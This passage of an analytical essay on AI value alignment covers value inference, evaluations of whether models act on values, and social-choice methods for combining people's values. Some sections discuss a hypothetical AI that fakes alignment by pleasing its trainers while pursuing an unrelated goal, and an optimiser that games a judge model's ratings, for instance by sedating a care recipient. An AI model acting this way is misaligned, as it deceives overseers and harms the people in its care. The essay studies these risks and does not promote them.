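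Acting cautiously doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose outcomes score between −1 and 1 and the AI makes one choice. If it picks home care and the man's real values favour the care home as strongly as possible, he loses 2 points. If it tosses a coin, his expected loss is still 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem that, whatever the AI does, some values consistent with the evidence would make the loss at least half of the worst possible.

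Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest, provided that the programming language is reasonable. But they only argue, from examples like the chocolate and the wine, that any sensible account is longer, so someone might still find a compact theory of human error. One candidate treats biases as efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited time, but they object that this approach would be extremely hard to carry out and assumes that people's goals match evolution's.

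People can work out one another's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. People share them only up to a point. In a study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

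### Duty, guilt or gossip

"A son keeps his mother at home, whatever he has to give up" is the kind of sentence a man might write from duty. He might also write it because he would feel unbearably guilty otherwise, or because he dreads what the neighbours would say. An assistant that wants to help him needs to know which, and it also needs to know how he stands towards the motive:

| Motive | A question that might reveal it | If he values it | If it gets in his way |
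|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Would he do this if nobody ever knew? | Help him keep her at home | Point out what he owes his children |
| Guilt | Would he relent if she asked to move? | Find an arrangement his conscience can accept | Help him get over the guilt |
| Fear of gossip | Would he relent if the neighbours never found out? | Protect the family's standing | Help him ignore the neighbours |

The man's answers to the questions in the second column would help a lot to separate the motives, so there is good reason to ask him. But they wouldn't settle which of the last two columns applies, because even a complete record of when he gives in to gossip would fit both a man who prizes his reputation and one who is ashamed of caring about it.

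He could say which he is, and most people would believe him. But saying something is also behaviour, and to treat it as evidence of his values we have to assume that people are fairly sincere and know what they value. That assumption is sensible, but the designer supplies it rather than getting it from the evidence, and it is sometimes wrong.

### The case for the model's own notion

Language models differ from an observer who starts with no normative assumptions, because their training text is full of them. Novels, advice columns, court judgments and family quarrels are largely about what people want and how they fail to get it. A model trained on them has absorbed many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. For example, if a man looks after his mother, the model will rarely conclude that he secretly wants her gone and is failing to act on that wish.

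A language model is trained on far more moral discussion than any committee writing a list of values has read. The nineteen Schwartz values have no entry for filial duty, whereas a model can discuss filial piety in several traditions, including the arguments within each about when a son may refuse his parents. A model can also respond to cases that no list anticipated. Suppose a mother with dementia is sitting in her own kitchen and begs to go home. Her family can't work out what to do from "respect her wishes" and "keep her safe" alone. A model can suggest that she may mean her childhood house, that she is frightened, and that looking at photographs with her may help more than arguing.

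People can also question the model. They can ask why it put duty above safety, then test its answer on a harder case. That is hard to do with a utility function hidden inside a machine.

Much of this case seems right, and I would rather have a decent model interpret the man's letter than rely on a fixed list with no interpreter. But the assumptions a model absorbs are those of particular people. The evidence suggests that its default values lean Western and cover an unusually narrow range, so it might treat a Georgian son's sense of duty as something he needs help getting over. It would then be using one group's idea of a reasonable person to fill the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

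### Do language models weaken the old worry?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about part of the alignment problem. Older discussions relied on stories about badly specified wishes. In one by Yudkowsky, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie gets her out in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called the story fairly realistic.

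Barnett distinguishes three things that an AI might do:

1. It might understand human values somewhere inside, where nobody can get at the knowledge.
2. It might give people a usable function, something they can ask how good an outcome is and get roughly the answer that an ordinary person would give.
3. It might care about those values and act to promote them.

He accepts that MIRI's researchers never doubted the first and always thought the third was hard. But he claims they also treated the second as hard, and quotes Soares as saying that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". He also claims that GPT-4 had come close to doing the second, since people could ask it about outcomes and get sensible answers, and it usually did what they meant instead of what they literally said.

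In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected advanced AI to predict people's judgements well. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the AI's *preferences*, and getting it into the AI's predictions doesn't do that. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work.

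Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expected preferences to be harder. He wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because a system that reasons badly about chemistry will fail at chemistry and probably at other subjects too. A system with the wrong goals faces no similar penalty and can be just as good at chemistry as one with the right goals.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose which mistakes training corrects. If half of the training examples reward treating people well, then a model that treats people badly gets corrected just as surely as one that gets its facts wrong. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might work out that pleasing its trainers serves that goal. It would then score as well in training as an AI that cared about people, so training would not favour either.

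This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with the roles reversed, since people are now the ones observing the AI. Its good behaviour could mean that it cares or that it is playing along, and training data can't show which, because both explanations fit all of it. But this doesn't show that the bad explanation is more likely, and Bensinger's critics could fairly ask for evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

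*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a reason for some optimism here. MIRI's writers often compare training to natural selection, which favored people who had descendants but produced people who use contraception. The essay replies that natural selection could not point human motives directly at genetic fitness, whereas today's models understand "honesty" and "harmlessness" early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their aims. It grants that a model could understand the concepts and still not be motivated by them.

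The disagreement also comes partly from two meanings of "human values". Barnett means roughly what ordinary people say when asked. His opponents often mean something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach after a great deal of thought. A model can be good at reporting what people say, but nobody can check how well it reports the conclusions they would reach, because nobody knows what those are.

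Barnett seems right to me on the narrower point. In those stories, getting a machine to recognise that a rescued mother should also be unhurt looked like a serious obstacle, but it no longer is for everyday cases. He doesn't claim that this solves the rest of the problem.

### A good judge may be a bad target

Another objection from Barnett's critics applies even if an AI sincerely tries to do what the model calls good. Soares argued that a model can answer ethical questions as well as an ordinary person without being able to identify a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can.

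A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model judges a million plans for caring for someone's mother. Ten are excellent, and it gives all ten the top mark. It also mistakenly gives the top mark to one in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 plans. The model judges a randomly picked plan correctly 99.99% of the time. But if an AI searches all million plans and picks at random from those with the top mark, it will choose one that doesn't deserve it about 100 times out of 110.

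The search can make matters worse in practice because it extends beyond ordinary plans. If the AI is rewarded whenever the model rates the mother as content based on a weekly report, better care will raise the score, but so will giving her a sedative or asking how she is only after lunch, when she is cheerful. The model might rate both tricks as bad if somebody described them, but it is given only the report, and the AI influences what goes into it.

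One commenter observed that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction for finding human values, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers can build a language model into the system so that it reviews every step of a plan. This makes it harder to fool the model by leaving things out, but a search for plans the model approves of can still find ones it approves by mistake.

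The risk depends heavily on the amount of optimisation. When a model suggests three options to the care-home writer and he picks one, an occasional misjudgement does limited harm. The same model would be much riskier as the sole measure of success for a system that arranges care for a whole country and keeps adjusting itself to raise its score.

### Does a model pick up the value or the habit?

Researchers have begun to test what models do with values rather than what they can say about them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain things thoroughly, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The choices so far fit both a preference for thorough explanations and a preference for family doctors, so an assistant could learn either one.

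The benchmark sets up this situation deliberately. It uses eleven values, six of them moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross (such as justice and not harming others) and five from Schwartz, including tradition and benevolence. It pairs these with 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address. A model first sees a user make a series of choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together. Then it has to predict a choice in which they come apart. With a made-up care example, it would look like this:

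| Stage | Option A | Option B | The user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Family duty, formal | Fairness, informal | A every time |
| Test | Family duty, informal | Fairness, formal | The model has to predict it |

In the test, a prediction of A follows the value and a prediction of B follows the style. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so guessing would give 0.50.

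Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 12,000 questions each. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.50. Giving the models forty examples instead of a handful did not improve the score. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. When models reasoned step by step, the score fell to 0.25, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling models to follow the underlying value raised the score only to 0.33.

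The score was highest for tradition, at 0.51, which is no better than chance. Models were more likely to follow values that they rated as distinctive and unpopular. This is only a correlation, but it might mean that a model detects an unusual commitment more readily than a value most people would name, such as kindness.

The test materials seem sound. When people knew which value a user preferred, they picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials. Models also did well when told which values were involved, so they could recognise the values but didn't use them to explain the user's choices.

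It is less clear that the models made a mistake. In the examples, the value and the style predict the user's choices equally well, so preferring the value is a normative assumption, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and they don't report how people score on the same task. I suspect people would score well above 0.30, but without that comparison the number mainly measures whether the models tend to follow value or style. The poor result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because those instructions told the models what to follow.

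The newest of these models are from April 2025, and current ones may do much better. The benchmark also tests whether a model can learn one user's values from a few examples, which is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than to Barnett's claim about moral judgement in general. The results count against an assistant that silently infers the care-home writer's values from his past choices, but they are much less relevant to one that asks him.

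### Does the advice match the stated values?

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares the values a model says it would encourage with the values in the advice it gives. The study uses 4,941 dilemmas written to avoid naming any value. For each dilemma, the model first says whether advice to the person facing it should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It then writes advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. A judging model marks which values the advice supports or opposes.

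The researchers measured the match with macro F1, averaged over the three possible answers. The table gives results for the 500 dilemmas that all four models received:

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

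All four did better than random labels, but not by much, and reasoning made three of them worse. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but the advice doesn't follow from it.

They also measured the distance between the values a model says it would encourage and those it encourages in its replies. Encouraging a value counts as 1, neutrality as 0 and discouraging as −1, and the distance is the sum of the differences over the ten values, divided by 20. Suppose a model says it would encourage tradition and security, but its reply to the care-home writer favours security and opposes tradition. Tradition is off by 2, so if the other nine values match, the distance is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. GPT-4o's average over the full set was 0.169 without reasoning and 0.179 with it, equivalent to a one-step difference on three or four of the ten values.

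GPT-4o's reasoning often included stimulation, power and achievement, which were then missing from its advice. Security and universalism were more likely to remain in the advice. The researchers suspect that later training trained the model to express socially acceptable values. If so, a man who asked whether he could take a promotion abroad and leave his mother's care to others might never hear the case for his career, even though it was in the model's reasoning.

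Some of the gap probably comes from the measurement. Good advice can't mention ten values, and the scoring treats any value the advice leaves out as neutral. A model loses points if its stated aim is to "encourage" benevolence but its advice doesn't mention it because the man plainly loves his mother already. The judge's errors also lower the match. The "actions" are written advice, and an agent that actually books a room in a care home might depart from its stated values more or less than the advice does.

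These objections apply less to the comparison between the two ways of writing advice, since the same judge scored both. It is reasonable to conclude that asking a model to reason about values first doesn't reliably bring its advice into line with them. Gemini 3 Flash did improve with reasoning, however, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. The researchers also report that having other models check and rewrite the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it.

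Both studies support a mild form of the distinction that Yudkowsky and Bensinger drew, since they show that a model can identify a value and then not act on it. They don't show that the models pursue a hidden goal, because ordinary carelessness or habits left over from training would explain the results. Neither study tests what happens when a capable system searches hard for plans that a model will approve.

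### What people value and what should be done

Even if a system served the letter-writers' values faithfully, people could still ask whether it should.

The letters might show, for example, that most writers expect daughters to look after ageing parents and sons to pay the bills. That could be an accurate finding about what they value, but an AI that took those values as a target would steer daughters out of their jobs. Anyone who objects to this isn't disputing the finding, so a larger sample or a higher kappa wouldn't resolve the objection. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's point that facts about what *is* can't yield a conclusion about what *ought* to be without a further assumption.

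A defender of the model's notion may reply that an AI should give people what they want and not second-guess them. This is also a contestable moral position, though many people find it attractive and it may be the best policy for most requests. The letters can't establish it, because a finding that people want something doesn't show that they should get it.

Learning what caused a value can weaken someone's confidence in it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how arguments that challenge values because of their evolutionary origins bear on alignment. Devotion to one's own relatives is an obvious candidate for such a challenge, since natural selection would favour it whether or not relatives deserve special treatment. But evolution presumably also shaped the sympathy that makes people object to favouritism, so a designer who rejected every value with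 an evolutionary history might have none left to aim at.

Asking people what they endorse is a better test than asking what moves them. Ashkinaze and colleagues borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. The care-home writer may be afraid of gossip and wish he weren't. A system that acted on that fear would match his behaviour but fail him. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the most extreme version of this idea, the target is what he would endorse if he knew and understood much more. But the further the target moves from the man as he is, the more the designer has to decide and the harder it is for the man to dispute the result.

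His endorsement also covers only his own motives. He might reflect for a year and sincerely conclude that a son's duty comes first, while his mother, who has to live with the decision, would rather be somewhere with a garden and people her own age.

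## Choosing whose values count and how to combine them

The care-home writer, his brother and their mother want different things, so an AI system that advises the family has to give somebody's values priority. A ministry faces the same problem with thousands of families and has to decide whose values count and what to do when they conflict.

### What an AI could be aligned with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that "aligned" can mean. Suppose the man tells an assistant, "Find a carer so that my mother can stay at home." The examples in the middle column are made up:

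| Target | What the assistant would do | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hire any carer, even an unqualified one | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as King Midas discovered |
| Intentions | Find a competent carer whom his mother would accept | People can intend harmful or ill-informed things |
| Revealed preferences | Arrange whatever his past choices suggest he likes | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may expect little |
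| Informed preferences | Arrange what he would want if he knew the risks and reasoned well | A well-informed person can still want something cruel |
| Interests | Arrange what is best for him, perhaps with more sleep and fewer sacrifices | What is good for him may be unfair to others |
| Values | Do what it ought to do by the moral standards of a person or society | Somebody has to choose the standards |

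The first five targets all focus on the man, so his mother matters only if he wants her to or if he benefits from her welfare. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that take instructions, preferences and interests into account but limit what each can justify.

Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, so an AI built on that theory would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel instead asks which principles people could fairly accept while keeping their different beliefs.

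One way to find out is to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be the son, the mother or a daughter expected to give up her job would probably want safeguards for all three. Gabriel thinks such people would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The veil is hypothetical, so somebody has to work out what people behind it would choose.

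### Whose values, and who objects

The user's values are an obvious candidate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a proposal by Kirk and colleagues called "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a model as long as it respects certain community rules. This leaves the man free to run his own life and doesn't require a whole country to agree about filial duty. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences can be misinformed or harmful, and that satisfying users can hurt society, as happened when the pursuit of "engagement" spread misinformation. The man's mother isn't the user, so only the bounds protect her, and someone other than the man has to set them.

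Developers currently set most of the bounds. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and Claude should still say so when the evidence is clear. Where moral traditions conflict, the constitution favours cooperation and terms that many different people could accept. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells the company's models to take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant positions fairly. It makes an exception for grave violations of human rights, such as slavery, which a model should plainly call wrong.

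Under either document, the model would probably give the care-home writer considerations rather than a verdict. Neither document lists those considerations, so the model's default standard still determines whether they include filial duty.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends a constitution of written principles as more transparent than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and their choices train it. The public can read and debate a constitution but can't easily see what a model learned from thousands of comparisons. One objection is that a company's staff wrote the principles without being elected by the people affected. A model also may not follow the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a trained model follows a particular principle in its constitution. In later tests, OpenAI's models sometimes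 broke the company's guidance.

Relying on values shared across cultures would reduce the company's discretion. Gabriel considers human rights the best candidate, because people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have argued for them. But the most widely accepted rights protect people from harm and give little guidance on where the mother should live. A right to good care would give more guidance but has less support worldwide. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they agreed on principles such as fairness but differed substantially on what those principles meant. Few of the guidelines came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

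Others would ask the public which principles to use. Voting and discussion can give principles a legitimacy that a company's document lacks, because people have endorsed them. But Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be doing the same. A fair vote could build such an injustice into the system.

Another option is to build separate models for different communities. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to a group of diners who split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. They also warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict, and that a government may need one system for everybody. If each of the two brothers consulted a model that reflects his values, they would still have to agree on where their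 mother should live.

### Why combining is not averaging

Weighting letters by age and region can correct for who wrote in, but it doesn't tell a ministry what to do when the writers disagree. Suppose three equally large groups rank three values:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy | Family duty | Safety |
| B | Family duty | Safety | Autonomy |
| C | Safety | Autonomy | Family duty |

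Suppose three groups of equal size rank three values. Group A ranks autonomy first, family duty second and safety third. Group B ranks family duty first, safety second and autonomy third. Group C ranks safety first, autonomy second and family duty third. Majority voting produces no winner, because each value loses to another by two to one. Averaging the ranks doesn't produce one either, because each value has an average rank of 2. Reporting that the public values all three equally would misdescribe everyone in the three groups.

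If the ministry holds the votes one after another, the order determines the result. If the first vote is between autonomy and family duty, autonomy wins but then loses to safety. Starting with family duty and safety instead makes autonomy the final winner, because family duty beats safety and then loses to autonomy. An official who knows the rankings can therefore pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

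Voting rules can break such cycles, but they do so in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options, which here become the same three values:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Autonomy | Family duty | Safety |
| 4 | Autonomy | Safety | Family duty |
| 9 | Family duty | Safety | Autonomy |
| 4 | Safety | Autonomy | Family duty |
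| 2 | Safety | Family duty | Autonomy |

The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and *safety* wins with 25 points to family duty's 24 and autonomy's 20. Instant runoff eliminates safety, which has the fewest first places, and *autonomy* then beats family duty by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the three head-to-head results but discards the narrowest, autonomy's 12–11 win over family duty, so *family duty* wins.

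Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a matter of finding a cleverer rule. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings and always gives a complete, consistent order.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
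- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem doesn't rule out fair collective decisions, although it is often taken to. Many sets of rankings contain no cycle, and majority voting works well between two options. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to relax the third condition, so that the collective order of family duty and safety can depend partly on where people place autonomy. The theorem also covers only rankings, so rules that use the strength of people's preferences can avoid it, but then somebody has to decide how one person's "strongly" compares with another's.

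Every rule for combining preferences fails in some way, so the choice should depend on which failures matter most for AI. One such failure is sensitivity to near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones. Suppose 52% of people want home care and 48% want a care home. If the ballot lists "home care with morning visits" and "home care with evening visits" separately, and the 52% split evenly, the care home wins a simple vote with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues expect chatbots to produce many near-identical answers, and note that the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use, handles clones badly. Extracted values could have the same problem if "filial duty" and "duty to parents" are listed separately.

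People may also exaggerate. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the average is 5 when the third rater reports 3 and 4 when that rater reports 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so this rater would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

Ordinary RLHF combines people's judgements without anyone openly choosing a rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank each set of answers, combining the rankings by a stated rule and training the model on the result. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the rule could combine predictions for a representative population. This would require fewer human ratings, but if the model misunderstood a small community, its wrong predictions would be counted as that community's views. Research in this area has since grown,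 and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs of when alignment methods violate desirable voting properties.

### Representing disagreement in one model

A model doesn't always have to pick a winner. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems represent or serve several sets of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions. The example questions and answers here are made up:

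| Kind of pluralism | Response to "Should my mother move to a care home?" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective, such as Confucian ethics | Some perspectives may be unacceptable, and broad ones invite stereotypes |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Somebody has to choose the population, and harmful views appear in proportion |

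Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers politically acceptable. It suits advice, as long as the model doesn't present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys but would be odd for giving advice. If 60% of a population favoured home care, the model would, by chance, tell four in ten users with the same problem the opposite.

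Researchers have since built systems of the first two kinds. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), in an earlier system called Modular Pluralism, models for different communities contributed answers and another model summarised them. A minority's reasons could easily disappear in that summary. The 2026 paper instead describes a single small model trained to give several perspectives directly, without a separate summary. The model still has to select the perspectives.

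*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for steerable pluralism that adapt a model to a user or group from little information. A correct answer doesn't prove that the adaptation worked, because a model could recommend what a Georgian grandmother would recommend for reasons she would reject. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's decision-making process and found that, in one domain, models with similarly accurate outputs differed greatly in how well they followed it.

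Sorensen, Moore and colleagues present evidence that standard alignment training can reduce distributional pluralism, which fits the narrow range of values that models cite in moral dilemmas.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Instead of inferring a public's values from texts, developers can ask people what principles they want. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with 1,002 adults in the United States. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that everyone had to have some familiarity with generative AI. The process had five steps:

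1. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using the online platform Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after voting on 30.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. This left 275 of the 1,127 that participants had contributed.
3. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
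4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution at the time. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to a model.
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

Multiplying the shares gives each opinion group some protection. Suppose 99% of a large group and 60% of a group half its size agree with a statement. The statement has 86% support overall, but its score is 0.59 (0.99 × 0.60), well below the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description seems accurate for communities too small to form their own opinion group, since their votes are averaged into a larger group's.

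The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. It also represented Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give opinions.

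Participants agreed on most statements, which Huang, Liao and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. Some of that agreement probably comes from vague wording. One of the resulting principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which people could support while disagreeing about which qualities are good. The researchers also lost some distinctions when they merged statements by hand. They folded "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial", although someone might think it fair to favour the person with the most to lose.

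Participants approved principles one at a time and never said which should prevail in a conflict, so the researchers left the hardest decisions to the model. If the public wants an assistant to both respect autonomy and prevent harm, the model's default standard determines what it tells a frail woman who insists on living alone. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution.

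### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out which value should prevail, and when. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

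GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If people gave a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what a person attends to when living by a value, excluding anything that is only a means to an end. For the care-home writer, a card called "filial duty" might include "chances to give back what she gave me" and "moments when she feels she still belongs here". Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied. The cards give much more detail than a vote for "family", and two people who use the same word can find out that they mean different things.

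GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

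About 97% of participants ended up with a values card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. The researchers also hoped that the values of people with relevant experience would rank highly without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more participants' judgements were added, its PageRank position improved, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but the result covers one value on one question, and that value appeared in only 22% of those conversations.

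GPT-4 had a great deal of influence over the graph because the researchers used it to ask the questions, word the cards, label the situations, choose which values to compare and write the stories. Approving a card that a model has written is a form of acceptance check and has the same weaknesses. The stories are a bigger concern because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A story in which a son learns to put his mother's comfort above his promise could persuade many readers, but so could a story in which he learns the reverse. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway participants. Researchers could measure how much by showing some people a story that moves from one value to the other and showing other people the reverse.

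The graph contained only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They say their process has no way to resolve cycles, and suggest voting or separate personalised models instead. The study covered only three questions and one country, so it's hard to know how common cycles would be elsewhere. At the time, the researchers had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, so the study shows that people liked the process but doesn't show that it leads to better behaviour. Still, people can inspect and dispute the graph, unlike coherent extrapolated volition.

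### When people use the same word

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people ask of an AI when nobody gives them options. They analysed 1,500 written answers from the PRISM dataset, in which English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described how an AI should always behave. A researcher coded the answers with a list of values adapted from Schwartz's theory. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by helpfulness and friendship at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

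Truthfulness would clearly win a vote, but respondents meant different things by it, so a model trained to be "truthful" has to choose among their meanings. Many just wanted correct facts. Some wanted all sides of an issue so that they could judge for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review, and some wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". Depending on the meaning chosen, the care-home writer could get accident statistics, both brothers' arguments, a geriatrician's advice or a blunt opinion about care homes.

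Other requests directly conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many people also attached conditions, such as allowing something only if the user asks for it, and an overall average would hide these conditions as well as the disagreements.

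The percentages are approximate. Two people coding the same sample reached a kappa of only 0.49, and the main coder had seen a language model's labels before finishing her own. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Respondents were also describing a chatbot, and people often leave out what they take for granted. Only one of the 1,500 asked for an AI that honours elders, but this doesn't mean the others don't value their parents.

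People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. When the researchers checked 50 of the dataset's conversations, they found two in which a user had preferred the answer with the most factual errors. A system trained on those choices would learn to be less truthful, even though the users may well have wanted the truth.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that problems arise before anyone chooses a voting rule. Someone's preference for home care doesn't show why they prefer it. Some values may also have no common scale, so a person can be torn between duty and safety without ranking either higher or considering them equal. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently doesn't determine which preferences deserve to be satisfied.

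They propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. An assistant that advises families about care might be expected to describe risks honestly, make sure the parent's wishes are heard and avoid taking sides between siblings. Both brothers could accept these rules while disagreeing completely about what a son owes his mother. This resembles Gabriel's idea of principles that people endorse for different reasons.

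A defender of social choice can reply that the field no longer deals only with preferences. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it also studies how to combine approvals, grades and judgements about whether statements are true. They suggest treating ethical principles as the "voters" that rank a model's answers. On this view, the objection is a good reason to collect better information from people, but not to abandon formal rules for combining it.

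Another reply is that negotiation doesn't avoid the problem of combining values. If the parties can't agree on whether the assistant should override the wishes of a parent with dementia, they still need some way to decide. Voting on proposed standards can fail in the same way as voting on values: among three groups, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Relying on preferences also leaves people in charge of their own lives, whereas a committee that defines the proper role of an adviser could impose its own idea of a good family.

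Both replies seem right, but they answer only part of the objection. A voting rule can't recover reasons that nobody collected, and a count of preferences for home care doesn't distinguish the dutiful son from the one who fears gossip. Role standards are most useful where people can agree on how an adviser should behave without agreeing on what the family should do. The ministry would still need to say who takes part in the negotiation, and a parent who can no longer write letters would need someone to speak for her.
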